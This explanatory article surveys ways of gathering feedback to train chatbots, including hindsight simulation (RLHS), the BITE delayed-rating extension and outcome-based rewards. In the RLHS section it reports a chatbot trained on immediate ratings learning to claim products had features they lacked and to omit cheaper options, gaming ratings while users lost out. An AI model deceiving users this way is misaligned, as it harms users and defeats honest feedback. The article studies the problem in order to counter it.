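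Telling raters which feature to look at works only if they can perceive it. Anyone can see how close a mug comes to a laptop, but a rater comparing two tax deadlines has to know the rule or look it up. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers missed most factual errors in assertive answers, even when instructed to look facts up. A targeted question about accuracy therefore needs to go to someone with the right knowledge or come with a source.

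The decline in the simulation also points to a risk of asking raters only focused questions. From such questions alone, the developer would learn that raters like accuracy and brevity, but not how much of one they would give up for the other. Some comparisons need to let raters weigh all qualities together.

### Ratings after a simulated outcome

When advice causes harm later, even an attentive expert may be unable to judge it on the spot. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, reveal the consequences before asking for feedback. (The name stands for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation.)

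Their main test is a shop with three products. The chatbot sees every product's features, but the customer has to ask about them. A typical customer needs a television with 8K resolution and wants the cheapest one that has it. Training data come from simulated customers in four steps:

1. A language model plays the customer, talks to the chatbots of two shops and decides what to buy in each.
2. A simulator works out what happens next, for instance that the television turns out not to have 8K resolution.
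3. The customer compares the two shops in the light of both the conversation and the outcome.
4. The researchers use these preferences for ordinary training, with either PPO or DPO.

For comparison, they trained chatbots on preferences that the simulated customer gave before learning the outcome. They then measured the customer's true utility, which is −1 for a product that lacks the required feature and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. If 8K televisions cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the first gives a utility of 1 and the second 0.77.

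With Llama 2 7B and PPO, training on immediate feedback raised simulated satisfaction to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while true utility fell to −0.71. The chatbot had started claiming that products had features they lacked. Training on feedback given after the outcome produced satisfaction of 0.41 and true utility of 0.18.

A language model supplied all the training feedback, but 200 people took part in the final test. Each talked to one of two versions of Llama 3 8B, decided whether to buy a product and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the chatbot again. Buyers could then keep or return the product, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

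| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Later rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost the same at the end of the conversation, but their later ratings differed clearly. A reward model fitted to the first ratings would have learned little preference for the honest chatbot. The purchases were imaginary and the outcome appeared within minutes, so the study avoided most of the difficulties of collecting delayed feedback in real life.

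### How much depends on the simulator

Liang and colleagues attribute the benefit to who makes the prediction that determines the score. An immediate rating reflects the customer's expectations, which the chatbot can raise by making false promises. The simulator predicts the outcome without seeing the conversation, so promises can't affect its prediction. Even an inaccurate simulator therefore gives the chatbot no incentive to mislead. When the researchers replaced the 70-billion-parameter simulator with the chatbot's own 7-billion-parameter model, utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12.

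This protects against persuasion, but not against missing or wrong information in the simulator. In the shop, the simulator can read the outcome from a table of product features. To simulate the results of tax advice, it would need the correct deadline. If the simulator had the same wrong date as the assistant, the simulated user would file on that date, pay no penalty and give a good rating.

The simulation also has to show customers the relevant part of the outcome. In one of the paper's failures, a customer wants the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks, and the chatbot mentions only a suitable one for $950, although another costs $770. In that version of the training, simulated customers learned about the product they had bought but not about the alternatives. This customer would therefore have been satisfied, so the training would not have discouraged the omission. Showing customers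 the features of every product would fix this, but real buyers rarely find out so much.

A simulation must also run long enough to capture delayed effects. Liang and colleagues bound the error from stopping after N steps. If each step counts γ times as much as the one before and rewards vary by at most R, the estimated difference between two courses of action is off by at most γ^(N+1) · R / (1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and R = 1, the bound is 3.1 after ten steps and 0.05 after fifty. Detecting harm that takes six months to appear requires a simulator that stays accurate over six months of someone's life, which is far harder than looking up a screen resolution.

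### Asking real users again

*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces BITE, a browser extension that asks people to rate a chatbot's answer twice, so the later rating doesn't have to be simulated. BITE detects conversations on nine topics, such as travel, shopping and homework, and asks for a first rating. It then checks the user's Gmail for a message on the same topic that shares enough words with the conversation. A booking confirmation, for instance, can trigger a request to rate the travel advice again.

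Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations, of which 71 received both ratings, on average 44 hours apart. Only the trust ratings changed significantly. They fell in 32 cases and rose in 8, with an average change of −0.38 on a five-point scale (p = 0.045). Accuracy ratings fell in 20 cases and rose in 3, but the average change could be due to chance. The researchers tested five qualities on a small sample, so even the result for trust is weak.

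The interviews show more clearly what a delay can add. One participant confidently emailed colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described to her. A colleague replied that the policy had been repealed, and she lowered her rating. She had no special expertise and wasn't looking for an error, but she found one by acting on the answer. A user could discover a wrong tax deadline in the same way.

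BITE collects ratings but trains no model. Nobody has yet shown that real ratings collected days or weeks later make a better reward.

### Scoring a conversation by how things turn out

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that providers should offer at least one optional mode that aims at users' long-term well-being. They would ask volunteers follow-up questions days or weeks later, and use the answers first for evaluation, then for training once validated. They describe a user who keeps asking for reassurance about a romantic interest's mixed signals. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable reply once, but repeated for weeks it can keep her from facing the situation, and ratings of single replies would not capture that effect.

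They propose three kinds of signal. The easiest to collect is a score for each reply, based on behaviour that psychologists associate with well-being, such as encouraging the user to consider another person's perspective. This can use ordinary single-answer data, but someone first has to show that the behaviour leads to better outcomes. The hardest to collect is a comparison of whole conversations by the regret or clarity that people report afterwards.

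Between these is a model that predicts the eventual outcome from an unfinished conversation. If Φ is the predicted chance of a good outcome, a reply that changes the conversation from s to s′ can earn an extra

Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

A reassuring reply that lowers the prediction from 60% to 45% would lose 0.15 immediately, instead of weeks later. In the standard form of this technique, Φ is zero once the conversation ends, so the extra rewards add up to the same total whatever the assistant says. They speed up learning without changing which behaviour earns the most. For the same reason, they can't correct a badly chosen outcome. Anderson and colleagues stress that someone must still decide what counts as a good outcome.

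### Cost, privacy and unclear cause

Developers can collect critiques by paying the raters they already have, but delayed feedback also requires tracking people after they leave. BITE reads users' email to decide when to ask for the second rating, and it records their browsing history as context for that rating. The history stays on the user's computer until the user agrees to share a specific period, but three of the eight participants still wanted finer control. Anderson and colleagues accept the privacy objection and ask for data collection to be voluntary and minimal. They also point out that companies already optimise for engagement, which can affect users' lives over time without anyone checking how.

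The hardest problem is telling whether the chatbot's advice caused the outcome. An email about a hotel booking doesn't prove that the user followed the advice, and a holiday can go badly even when the advice was good. Gebreegziabher and colleagues also can't rule out hindsight bias, and the repeated questions made at least one participant more critical of chatbots in general.

Random assignment would deal with much of this. Suppose a better version of an assistant lowers the share of users who later regret a decision from 30% to 27%. Detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power takes about 3,500 follow-ups per version. If 39% of conversations led to a follow-up, as in the BITE study, the company would need about 9,000 conversations per version. A large provider could easily collect that many, though the result would be biased if the version affected who answered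 the follow-up. But such a trial only evaluates a whole version of the assistant. Rewarding individual answers needs far more data, because luck and other people's advice affect every outcome. Delayed ratings therefore look more practical for deciding whether to release a model than for training one directly. A developer could also use a small number of them to check a simulator or an outcome predictor, which could then score every answer.

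With delayed ratings, as with immediate ones, users report only the harm they recognise. If the assistant has convinced a user that her brother is to blame, she may still be glad months later that she stopped speaking to him. Critics of Anderson and colleagues have the opposite worry, that an assistant trained to know better than its user will become paternalistic. Anderson and colleagues propose letting users choose the mode, see the reasons for any disagreement and overrule it.

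Individual follow-ups also miss effects spread across many users. At the end of term, a pupil could report that her own writing had got worse, but not that 29 classmates had received the same argument. Anderson and colleagues want training to account for harm to others and the erosion of shared facts. Measuring these requires data from many users.
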